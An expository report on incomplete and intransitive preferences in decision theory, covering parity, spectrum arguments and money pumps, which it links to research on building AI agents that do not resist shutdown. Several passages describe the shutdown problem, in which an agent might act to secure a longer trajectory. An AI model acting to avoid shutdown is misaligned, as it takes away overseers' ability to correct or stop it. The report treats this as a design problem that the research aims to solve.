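# Incomplete and Intransitive Betterness as a Decision Rule for Artificial Agents

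## Betterness, preference and choice

Decision theory studies how an agent's values and beliefs should guide its choices. Its standard model starts from a ranking of everything the agent could choose, which compares every pair of options and contains no cycles. With two further assumptions about risk, the model implies that the agent chooses as if it were maximising an average score, its expected utility.

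Many philosophers doubt that a sensible ranking must be complete and transitive. Some pairs of options are hard to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. In other cases, each comparison looks reasonable alone, but together the comparisons violate transitivity. These doubts mostly concerned human beings until AI safety researchers found a practical use for rankings that lack one or both properties. An artificial agent with such a ranking might not resist being switched off.

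### One relation and what follows from it

A binary relation on a set of options is a condition that each ordered pair of options either meets or fails. For example, "heavier than" is a binary relation on parcels. The relevant relation here is weak betterness, "at least as good as", written ≽. Suppose a driver compares three routes to the same town by journey time alone. Route A takes 20 minutes, and routes B and C take 30 each.

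| Is the row at least as good as the column? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |

We compare two routes by looking up the pair in both directions. A is at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A, so A is better than B. This relation, where weak betterness holds in only one direction, is called strict betterness and written ≻. B and C are each at least as good as the other, so they are equally good, written ~. Two options are unranked, or incomparable, if neither is at least as good as the other, but no pair in this table is unranked.

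Parent (2024), in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, begins with the weak relation rather than strict betterness because it makes ties easier to tell apart from incomparable pairs. Someone who knows only that neither of two routes is better than the other cannot tell whether the routes tie or are incomparable. In the table, a tie has two yeses and an incomparable pair has two noes.

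### Completeness, transitivity and their weaker relatives

A relation ≽ is complete if, for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. It is transitive if X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. The driver's table has both properties, as does any ranking by a single number.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose route C runs along a river and the driver has no way of setting scenery against minutes, so that every cell comparing C with A or B turns to "no". The relation is now incomplete. It is still transitive, since no chain of comparisons passes from C to another route. (A is still better than B while C is unranked against both, which makes this a small case of a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives an improvement to one of the options.)

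The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example of a relation that is complete but not transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar, the next has one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so each cup is as good as its neighbour. If the relation were transitive, the cup with 999 grains would be at least as good as the one with none, but it is plainly worse to a drinker who dislikes sugar.

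Transitivity fails here because of the ties. The strict part of the relation can still be transitive, in which case the relation is called quasi-transitive. Suppose the drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds 100 grains. If cup X is better than cup Y, and Y is better than cup Z, then X has over 100 grains fewer than Y and over 200 fewer than Z, so X is better than Z. The coffee ranking is therefore quasi-transitive but not transitive.

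Every transitive relation is quasi-transitive. If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, transitivity gives X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y would give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So X is strictly better than Z.

Acyclicity is weaker still. It rules out only cycles, which are chains of strict betterness that return to their start. Every quasi-transitive relation is acyclic, because a cycle of strict steps would make some option better than itself. But an acyclic relation need not be quasi-transitive, as a variant of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory shows. Suppose a buyer compares three cars, and a different feature stands out in each comparison. A is better than B because it is faster, and B is better than C because it is safer. Between A and C, looks stand out, and the two look equally good. A is therefore not better than C, and quasi-transitivity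 fails. The relation is still acyclic, because no strict step leads back to A. If C looked better than A, there would be a cycle and acyclicity would fail too.

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's rankings into one, proposed quasi-transitivity and acyclicity as ways around Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which assumes a transitive group ranking. Parent discusses a further condition from the same literature, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of "at least as good as" rankings in which at least one option is strictly better than the next. This condition treats tied options differently from unranked ones. If A and C are tied on looks, the three cars violate it, because C is at least as good as A, A is better than B, and B is better than C. If A and C are unranked instead, there is no such circle and the condition holds.

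### From a ranking to expected utility

The options in a finite set can be numbered so that better options get higher numbers and ties get equal numbers if and only if the betterness relation is complete and transitive. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, record only order, so they can't be used to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes scored 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Rescoring the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

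In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Two of these, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions above applied to lotteries.

Continuity requires that if outcome B is better than A but worse than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski describes this geometrically, saying that mixing two gambles in the right proportion can reach any point between them.

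Independence requires that the comparison between two lotteries not depend on the part they share. If B is at least as good as A, then a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of C must be at least as good as a 30% chance of A with the same 70% chance of C. This holds whatever C is and whatever the percentages are.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility:

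EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The utilities come from the agent's preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. An even gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so the traveller should prefer Bangkok to it. Only the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well.

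An agent that meets the axioms has preferences that fit the formula, even if it never calculates anything. This result depends on the axioms, and each has critics. Many people think no chance of winning $10 is worth any risk of death, which conflicts with continuity, although the same people would risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

The economist Maurice Allais raised a problem for independence. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, the safe lottery pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe lottery. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either lottery, and many of the same people take the risky one. By independence they should not switch, because in each choice the two lotteries pay the same on tickets 35 to 100.

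Completeness is arguably the easiest axiom to give up as a requirement of rationality. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent has but doesn't require it to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, keep a weaker requirement that it must be possible to fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other rational condition. The driver with the river route meets this requirement, since she could place C below B, between B and A, or above A.

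### Better, preferred and picked

This report has so far used "better" and "prefers" almost interchangeably. That does no harm to the logic, because both seem to have the same structural properties. But a preference is an agent's own comparison of two options, whereas one option can be better than another even if no one thinks so. A choice is an action. For example, route A may be the best way for the driver to go, but she may prefer B because she believes a false report of roadworks on A, and she may end up on C because she misreads a sign.

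Economists have long disagreed about how closely preference depends on choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent picks X from some menu that also contains Y. An agent that always has to pick something then has complete preferences by definition. Those who take preferences to be mental states object that choices also depend on beliefs. For example, a student's choice of university course depends partly on what she expects it to lead to. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. Some who take preferences to be mental states deny that machines have them, but accept that a machine may behave as if it did. Functionalists, who identify a preference by its role in producing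 behaviour, can attribute preferences to machines without that reservation.

For artificial agents, we can avoid the dispute by giving "preference" a technical meaning. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines it in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always pick X in a choice between the two, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would pick between them at random. He uses the word as shorthand for what the agent would do, and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is nothing more than this.

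The definition is about dispositions, so a single choice is very weak evidence of what an agent prefers. Even if the agent picks at random over many trials, the options could be either tied or unranked. To find out which, an experimenter has to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent will then always pick the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may still pick at random.

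The same behaviour can even fit two descriptions. Suppose an agent always picks A over B but picks at random between C and either of them. If random picking here means that C is unranked, the agent's preferences are transitive and incomplete. On the simplest choice-based definition, C ties with both A and B, so the preferences are complete and intransitive. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which description is correct. Thornley's transitivity condition avoids this problem because it covers only reliable picks. It says that an agent that always picks X over Y and Y over Z must always pick X over Z. This is quasi-transitivity in the vocabulary above, and Thornley thinks it very plausible that developers can train agents to satisfy such a simple condition.

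Other writers connect a lack of preference with inertia, so that an agent with no preference between X and Y keeps whichever it already has. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. For example, a driver at a fork has not already taken either road.

Designers care about incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable agent that will not resist being turned off. If an agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, a slight improvement to the late option will make it prefer that option and perhaps act to secure it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore train agents to lack preferences between trajectories (the possible "lives" of an agent) of different lengths. Their target is stricter than Thornley's definition of lacking a preference,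 which an agent meets even if it picks the longer trajectory 99 times in 100. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent scores highest in this training when it makes every available length equally likely.

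## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Sometimes neither of two options seems better, even after one is slightly improved. Philosophers have studied such cases for decades, and the best known comes from Joseph Raz. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), a person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't appear to be, so the careers don't seem equally good either.

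### The small-improvement argument

Let X be the musical career, Y the legal career, and Y+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument has three premises:

1. X is not better than Y, and Y is not better than X.
2. Y+ is better than Y.
3. Y+ is not better than X.

Therefore, X and Y are not equally good. Given the first premise, X is then neither better than Y, worse than Y, nor equal to it.

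The first premise rests on the many ways in which the careers differ and the lack of an obvious rate for exchanging artistic satisfaction against security. The second is hard to deny if only the salary changes. Accepting the third is then largely a matter of consistency, because a small raise, such as the ten dollars in Ruth Chang's version of the example, does not settle how satisfaction and security compare.

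In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject the conclusion but show that it follows from the premises if the relation "at least as good as" is transitive. Suppose X and Y were equally good. Y+ is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as X, so Y+ is at least as good as X. By the third premise, Y+ is not better than X, so X must be at least as good as Y+. Since Y is at least as good as X, Y is also at least as good as Y+, which contradicts the second premise.

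The conclusion does not follow without transitivity. The coffee drinker described earlier notices a difference only when it exceeds 100 grains of sugar. The drinker prefers cup Y+ (60 grains) to cup Y (200 grains) but cannot tell cup X (150 grains) from either, so all three premises hold even though X and Y tie. Someone could therefore accept every judgement about the careers and keep completeness by giving up transitivity. The coffee case is a poor model for careers, though, because people can easily tell a lawyer's life from a clarinettist's.

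The argument was made about preferences before it was made about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the possibility in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented an argument in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Thornley gives an example with ice cream. On Monday the shop has pistachio and mint, and he picks between them at random. On Tuesday chocolate chips arrive, and he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably takes mint with chips over plain mint.

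No utility function can represent these preferences if it gives each flavour a single real number, with a higher number meaning that a flavour is preferred and equal numbers meaning that neither is. Pistachio would need the same number as mint and the same number as mint with chips, so the two mints would have equal numbers. But mint with chips must have a higher number than mint to represent the Wednesday choice.

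Suppose pistachio scores 5 for richness and 1 for freshness, plain mint scores 1 and 4, and mint with chips scores 2 and 4. An agent has the preferences in the example if it prefers one flavour to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on at least one. Those preferences are transitive, so the pattern is consistent even though no single scale can represent it.

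### Gaps and indifference

If an agent prefers A to B, we call A a sweetening of B and B a souring of A. We can use these terms to define exactly the two ways an agent can lack a preference between options.

An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it lacks a preference between them, but any sweetening of either option would make it prefer that option and any souring would make it prefer the other. An agent has a preferential gap between X and Y if it lacks a preference between them and at least one sweetening or souring of either option would still leave it without a preference.

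A customer who likes chips is indifferent between two identical scoops of mint, so if the seller adds chips to one, she will take that one. She has a gap in her preferences between plain mint and pistachio if she prefers neither, and still prefers neither after the seller adds chips to the mint.

These definitions match the distinction between tied and unranked options only under two conditions. First, weak preference has to be transitive. Otherwise the coffee drinker would count as having a "gap" between the cups with 150 and 200 grains, even though the drinker ranks them as tied. Second, the set of options has to include small enough improvements. If the shop sold only pistachio and plain mint, neither would have a sweetening or a souring, and the customer would count as indifferent by default.

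### Local and global gaps

Thornley has a gap between pistachio and mint, but he would prefer the pistachio if the seller put raisins in the mint. His preferences are locally incomplete, meaning that a large enough sweetening or souring closes the gap. A globally incomplete agent has gaps that no sweetening or souring closes. Thornley's proposal for keeping agents shutdownable calls for global gaps between trajectories of different lengths.

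He compares these gaps to those in Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism, a view in population ethics that ranks populations of the same size but leaves populations of different sizes unranked. On this view, a population of eleven people is neither better nor worse than a population of ten, however good the eleven lives are. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, contrast this with a more moderate view, on which adding a person makes two outcomes incomparable only if that person's life has a certain mix of triumphs and tragedies. On the moderate view, the gap is local because a good enough life makes the outcomes comparable.

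Global gaps can arise when options fall into two families. Options within each family are ranked by a number, but no option in one family is ranked against any option in the other. This relation is transitive because every chain of comparisons stays within one family. Thornley argues that once we accept that incompleteness is possible, we have no reason to think it has a maximum size.

That seems right about which preferences an agent could have, but it is much harder to accept as a claim about value. Same-number utilitarianism implies that eleven flourishing lives are no better than ten miserable ones. The small-improvement argument can't support that conclusion, because its third premise is plausible only when the improvement is small. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores variants of the argument that use huge improvements.

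### Rival readings of the hard cases

Raz accepts that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good. He calls such options incomparable, and on his view there is nothing more to say about how the two careers rank.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that there is a fourth way for two items to compare, which she calls "on a par". Her best-known example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor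 in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. If "comparable with" is vague in the way "heap" is, we should not trust a long chain of small steps. If it is precise, Elson thinks the argument either begs the question or has no force against an opponent.

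James Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed a related idea, that some items are only roughly equal. In Parfit's example a novelist and a poet compete for a literary prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but it need not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. (Joshua Gert, whose proposal Rabinowicz discusses in *Modeling Parity and Incomparability*, explains parity by treating value comparisons as normative.)

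John Broome attributes the hard cases to vagueness. He holds the musical career fixed and lines up legal careers from much worse than it to much better. Somewhere in the middle is a zone where neither career seems better. Broome argues that if this zone contains more than one legal career, the claims that they are better or worse than the musical one are neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald. The alternative is that all these claims are false.

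Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose it were false throughout the zone that either career is better, but the zone had a vague upper edge. For a legal career on that edge, it would be false that the musical career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the principle, the legal career would be better, so it could not be a borderline case. A zone of incomparability therefore cannot have vague edges, and Broome thinks that "better than" is vague.

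The principle has many critics. Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's suspicion of incomparability, offer a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so at least some of the crown must already be part of it. Similar reasoning about the statue and all the bronze together implies that some of the crown is not yet part of it. Neither conclusion should follow from an indeterminate case.

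Defenders of the vagueness reading have a simpler argument that doesn't need the principle. Almost everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague. If vagueness explains the career case, we don't need to add incomparability or a fourth relation.

On the last reading, either one career is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Chang rejects this reading in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* as part of her argument by elimination. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears set ordinary uncertainty aside in their own case, a choice between becoming an artist and becoming a banker. Even if we specify both lives completely, neither seems better. This rules out ignorance of the facts about the two lives, but we may still not know the correct way to weigh those facts.

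### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend the general claim about language that, for any comparative "more F", if two things can be assessed for how F they are, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The restriction to things that can be assessed excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is taller than the Eiffel Tower.

Their first argument starts from inferences that speakers treat as valid. We readily conclude from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers could be incomparable, this inference would fail, because neither would be as good as the other and neither would be better.

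A defender of incomparability might answer that such sentences presuppose that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals, which usually preserve a sentence's presuppositions. For example, "Even if Sue stops smoking, she will have many risk factors" still implies that Sue smokes. But "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" sounds fine when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and a listener wouldn't object that the speaker had assumed the papers were comparable.

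Their second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, on which anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose two clarinet careers that differ by ten dollars in salary are both incomparable with some legal career. The same should hold for every such pair along the salary scale, so a chain of incomparable pairs links the worst clarinet career to the best. Somewhere on that chain, a career that isn't good, C, is next to one that is, C+, and some legal career L is incomparable with both. If L is good, it is better than C. If L isn't good, C+ is better than L. Either way, L is comparable with one of them, so the chain can't link the worst clarinet career to the best.

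A defender who accepts a break at the line between good and not good would also have to accept breaks at "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", since similar principles hold for each. Dorr and colleagues find these breaks unprincipled, because trade-offs between a career's different merits look just as hard on either side of each line.

The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability, given other assumptions he accepts about value. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) also defends the possibility of incomparability against arguments from this principle.

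A small model shows how Strong Monotonicity could fail. Suppose careers have two scores, and one career is better than another exactly when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Suppose also that a career is good exactly when it is better than a neutral career that scores 0 and 0. A career that scores 1 and 1 is good, but one that scores 5 and −3 is not, because it is incomparable with the neutral career. Yet the good career is not better than the other, because its first score is lower. Someone who already accepts incomparability therefore has a clear reason to expect exceptions to Strong Monotonicity, but still has to explain why it sounds so obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

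Dorr and colleagues also try to explain why the small-improvement argument is tempting. When people say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny, they may mean only that none of these comparisons definitely holds. Standards can also shift partway through the argument. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would have broken the tie. The committee is using a coarse standard, but comparing Y with Y+ requires a fine one.

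Whether such options exist remains an open question. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from comparability and acknowledge that opponents may see these as more reasons to reject it. Tarsney and colleagues argue for completeness on different grounds, using principles about lotteries.

### Gaps that someone designs

Much of this dispute concerns what "better" means or how value is structured, and a designer who wants an agent with gaps can avoid most of it. Dorr and colleagues exempt stipulated relations. For example, logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which leaves many pairs of propositions unranked. Thornley's behavioural definition of "prefers" is also a stipulation, and he regards the ice-cream pattern as undeniable given that definition. However careers compare in value, an agent can pick at random between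 X and Y and between X and Y+, but always pick Y+ over Y.

Whether two options are incomparable or on a par makes no difference to such an agent unless its designer gives it a different choice rule for each case. Vagueness matters more, because an agent could handle it in different ways. Suppose several ways of weighing richness against freshness are all acceptable. If the agent permanently adopts one of them, its preferences become complete. If it instead picks one at random for each choice, it can keep a gap in its preferences, but only while some acceptable weighings favour one option and some favour the other. A large enough improvement to one option may make all of them favour it, so vagueness of this kind will often produce only local gaps.

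The ignorance reading should matter most to designers. Suppose an agent believes that X is worth either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and that Y is worth 6. If it maximises expected utility, it values X at 6 and is indifferent between X and Y. Raising Y to 6.1 makes it prefer Y. Uncertainty about a complete ranking has therefore made the options equal for the agent, when the designer wanted them to be neither better, worse nor equal. The agent may also have a reason to investigate what X is worth, and once it knows, it will prefer one option even if neither has improved.

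The older dispute still matters for an agent that is supposed to act on someone else's values. If a client can't rank two careers because she knows too little about them, an artificial adviser can help by finding out more. If the careers are incomparable, more information may never produce a ranking, and an adviser that reports one anyway attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

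## Cyclic betterness and its exploitation

Unlike an agent with gaps, which leaves some pairs of options unranked, an agent with a cycle may rank every pair. But it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever of the three it has, it would rather have another. Reasonable comparisons can lead to such preferences, perverse as they look, through a long series of small trade-offs or a rule that combines several dimensions of value.

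### A spectrum of pains

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" may itself be cyclic. Their best-known cases are spectrum arguments, which link two very different options through a series of similar ones. In the series below, each pain is one point less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long. E1 is a month of torture, and E9 is a mosquito bite that itches for 21 years.

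| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | E6 | E7 | E8 | E9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

E1 seems better than E2, because E2 is almost as intense and lasts twice as long. The same reasoning makes E2 better than E3, and so on down to E9. But E9 also seems better than E1, since a month of torture is far worse than even 21 years of itching, and this completes a cycle.

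Toby Handfield, in *Rational Choice and the Transitivity of Betterness*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Trade-off: any unpleasant experience is better than one that is slightly less intense but lasts sufficiently longer.
- Spectrum: a finite series of small reductions in intensity leads from torture to a mosquito bite.
- Extremes: many years of a mosquito bite are better than a month of torture.
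- Transitivity: "better than" is transitive.

Trade-off and Spectrum together imply a series of pains, each better than the next. If betterness is transitive, E1 is better than E9, which contradicts Extremes.

Temkin's own version of Extremes is stronger. He holds that a mosquito bite is better than two years of torture however long the bite lasts. Handfield weakens the claim because he doubts that anyone can reliably imagine millions of years of itching, and because the paradox doesn't need the stronger version.

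Someone could escape the paradox by rejecting Extremes. An agent that multiplied intensity by months would score the torture at 10 and the mosquito bite at 512. It would avoid the cycle but choose the torture. Temkin suggests that Transitivity may be the easiest of the four claims to give up, though he doesn't consider the case for this decisive.

If Transitivity is false, it must fail somewhere in the series. E1 is better than E2 but not better than E9, so there is a first pain that E1 is not better than. Suppose it is E6. Then E1 is better than E5 and E5 is better than E6, but E1 is not better than E6. The argument shows that some such trio exists, but not which one.

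Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), discusses an everyday case of the same kind. People save time by walking across a lawn, and one more crossing never does visible damage, so each one seems worthwhile. After enough crossings, the lawn is in a bad state, and the time saved doesn't make up for it.

### Majority rule over three dimensions

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, describes a cycle with only three options. He compares three philosophers' work for depth, elegance and funniness. Suppose their scores are as follows.

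| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose also that one philosopher's work is better than another's if it scores higher on most dimensions. A is better than B because A's work is deeper and funnier. B is better than C because B's work is deeper and more elegant. And C is better than A because C's work is more elegant and funnier. The dimensions play the role of the voters in Condorcet's paradox from social choice theory, in which three voters with transitive preferences produce a cycle when they vote on each pair.

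Majority rule is not a very plausible way to combine values, because it ignores the size of the differences. Under it, C would still be better than A even if A scored a million for depth. Muñoz uses the rule only as an illustration.

Cycles also arise from the much more modest rule that one option is better than another overall if it is better on some dimensions and equally good on the rest. Rabinowicz takes an example from Schumm, in which a buyer compares boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each box holds a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer can't see small differences in shade.

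We can apply this to the philosophers by supposing that a difference of one point is too small to matter. A and B then tie on depth and funniness, but B is more elegant, so B is better than A. In the same way, C is better than B because C is funnier, and A is better than C because A is deeper. This is the earlier cycle in reverse. If we add the scores instead, everyone gets 6 and all three tie. So whether the ranking contains a cycle depends on how we combine the scores as well as on the scores themselves.

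### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin traces the appeal of transitivity to what he calls the internal aspects view. On this view, an outcome's value depends only on its own features, and the better of two outcomes is the one with the higher value. If these values are numbers on a single scale, betterness must be transitive.

He contrasts this with the essentially comparative view, on which which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we are comparing. For example, the difference in duration may determine which of E1 and E2 is better but matter little between E1 and E9, where the difference in intensity is so large.

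Population ethics provides a clearer example. Suppose we can bring about one of three outcomes. Each number in the table is a person's wellbeing, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | – |
| C | – | 5 | 20 |

Some people think that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and that an outcome can't be better or worse for a person who doesn't exist in the alternative. On this view, A is better than B because it is better for Alan, B is better than C because it is better for Betty, and C is better than A because it is better for Chico. Alan's wellbeing counts when we compare A with B but not when we compare A with C, because he doesn't exist in C. Temkin takes this as a sign that value is essentially comparative.

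Muñoz argues that a cycle can appear without any option's value changing. In the philosophers example, each philosopher keeps the same three scores in every comparison, and each dimension always has one vote. He thinks spectrum arguments can work the same way. In his example, each of 100 populations is ten times larger than the one before, but its members are slightly less well off. He gives each population two fixed scores, for average and total wellbeing. If two averages are less than 99 points apart, the population with the higher total is better, and otherwise the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

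The two accounts may differ only in how they describe the same rankings. Muñoz suspects the difference is real, because an outcome can be good in several ways regardless of what we compare it with, but he leaves the question open. Either way, an agent can have fixed, well-defined scores for everything it cares about and still have cyclic preferences.

### Two ways to keep transitivity

Handfield has two replies to Temkin. In his paper on rational choice he rejects Trade-off and says that some neighbouring pains are incomparable. Suppose the series has gaps between E3 and E4 and between E7 and E8, while all the other judgements stand. The pains then form two separate chains:

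E8 ≻ E9 ≻ E1 ≻ E2 ≻ E3

E4 ≻ E5 ≻ E6 ≻ E7

This relation is transitive, and E9 is still better than the torture. Only E4 and E8 have nothing better than them, so an agent that avoids inferior options will choose one of these. There must be at least two gaps. If the only gap were between E3 and E4, then E4 would be better than E9, E9 better than E1, and E1 better than E3. By transitivity, E4 would be better than E3, so there would be no gap between them.

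Handfield imagines that someone with such preferences might refuse to exchange a bout of flu for a longer migraine, and also refuse the opposite exchange. The person still refuses when either offer includes a small bonus, so this is a preferential gap.

Handfield has a good reason to doubt Trade-off first, because Extremes concerns a single stark contrast, whereas Trade-off has to hold at all eight steps. If we are 95% confident in each step and treat the steps as independent, we should be only 66% confident in all eight. But the steps look so alike that they are probably far from independent. It also seems arbitrary to put a gap between E3 and E4 but not between E2 and E3. Handfield admits that he can't say where the gaps are, and points out that Temkin can't say where transitivity fails either.

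His other reply, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, concerns what follows if value does depend on the alternatives. He proposes that we ask whether betterness is transitive while the set of available options stays fixed. E1 can then be better than E2 when only those two pains are available, and E9 better than E1 when only those two are available, but the judgements don't form a cycle within any one set of options. On this view, Trade-off and Extremes can both be accepted as claims about pairs, and they don't conflict with Transitivity.

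The drawback is that which of two options is better may reverse when other options become available. No transitive ranking of all nine pains can preserve every pairwise judgement. Handfield finds this less damaging than a cycle within a fixed set of options, which can leave every option worse than another available one.

Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, similarly holds that a rational agent's "pairwise preferences", its hypothetical choices between two options, can cycle even though its actual valuations can't. Rabinowicz explains that supposing only two options are possible may change the outcomes the agent expects from each. These distinctions may preserve the transitivity of value, but they don't stop an agent from choosing in a circle when someone offers it two options at a time.

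### The money pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original money-pump argument against an agent with cyclic preferences in 1955. In Gustafsson's version, from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a corrupt dean offers contract A to an academic who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each preference is strong enough that she would pay a $20 bribe to get the contract she prefers.

1. She pays $20 to exchange A for C.
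2. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays another $20 to exchange B for A.

She now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. At each step she chose the option she preferred, even after paying. (Other money pumps use gaps instead of cycles.)

One objection is that she didn't know the dean's plan. Anyone can lose to an opponent with more information, so a fair test of her preferences requires that she know the whole plan in advance. Frederic Schick argued that someone who saw where the trades were leading would refuse to continue.

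We can make this precise with backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last choice and reasons back to the first. Suppose the academic knows about all three offers and knows that the dean will stop if she refuses one.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers A with $60 spent to B with $40 spent. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 spent. Refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 spent, which she prefers, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A for free. She makes only that trade, so she avoids paying to get back to A even though her preferences are still cyclic.

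### A pump that works despite foresight

For a time, many philosophers, including Rabinowicz, thought that foresight protected cyclic agents in this way. In 1997 he found a money pump that exploits them despite their foresight. The trader makes offers in exactly three rounds and repeats any refused offer in the next round, so the agent's final holding depends only on how many times she trades.

| Trades | Final contract | Total paid |
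|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $0 |
| 1 | C | $20 |
| 2 | B | $40 |
| 3 | A | $60 |

She prefers each row to the one above it, so in the last round she will accept whatever the dean offers. In the second round she knows this, so accepting means making one more trade in total than refusing, and she accepts. In the first round she foresees accepting both later offers, so she will make two trades if she refuses now and three if she accepts. She prefers three, so she pays $60 to get A back.

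She also prefers making no trades to making three, but she never gets to choose between those outcomes. Refusing the first offer doesn't end the sequence, and she knows she will accept the next two. Rabinowicz shows that the result holds for any number of rounds, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse her preferences. With six rounds she would pay $120.

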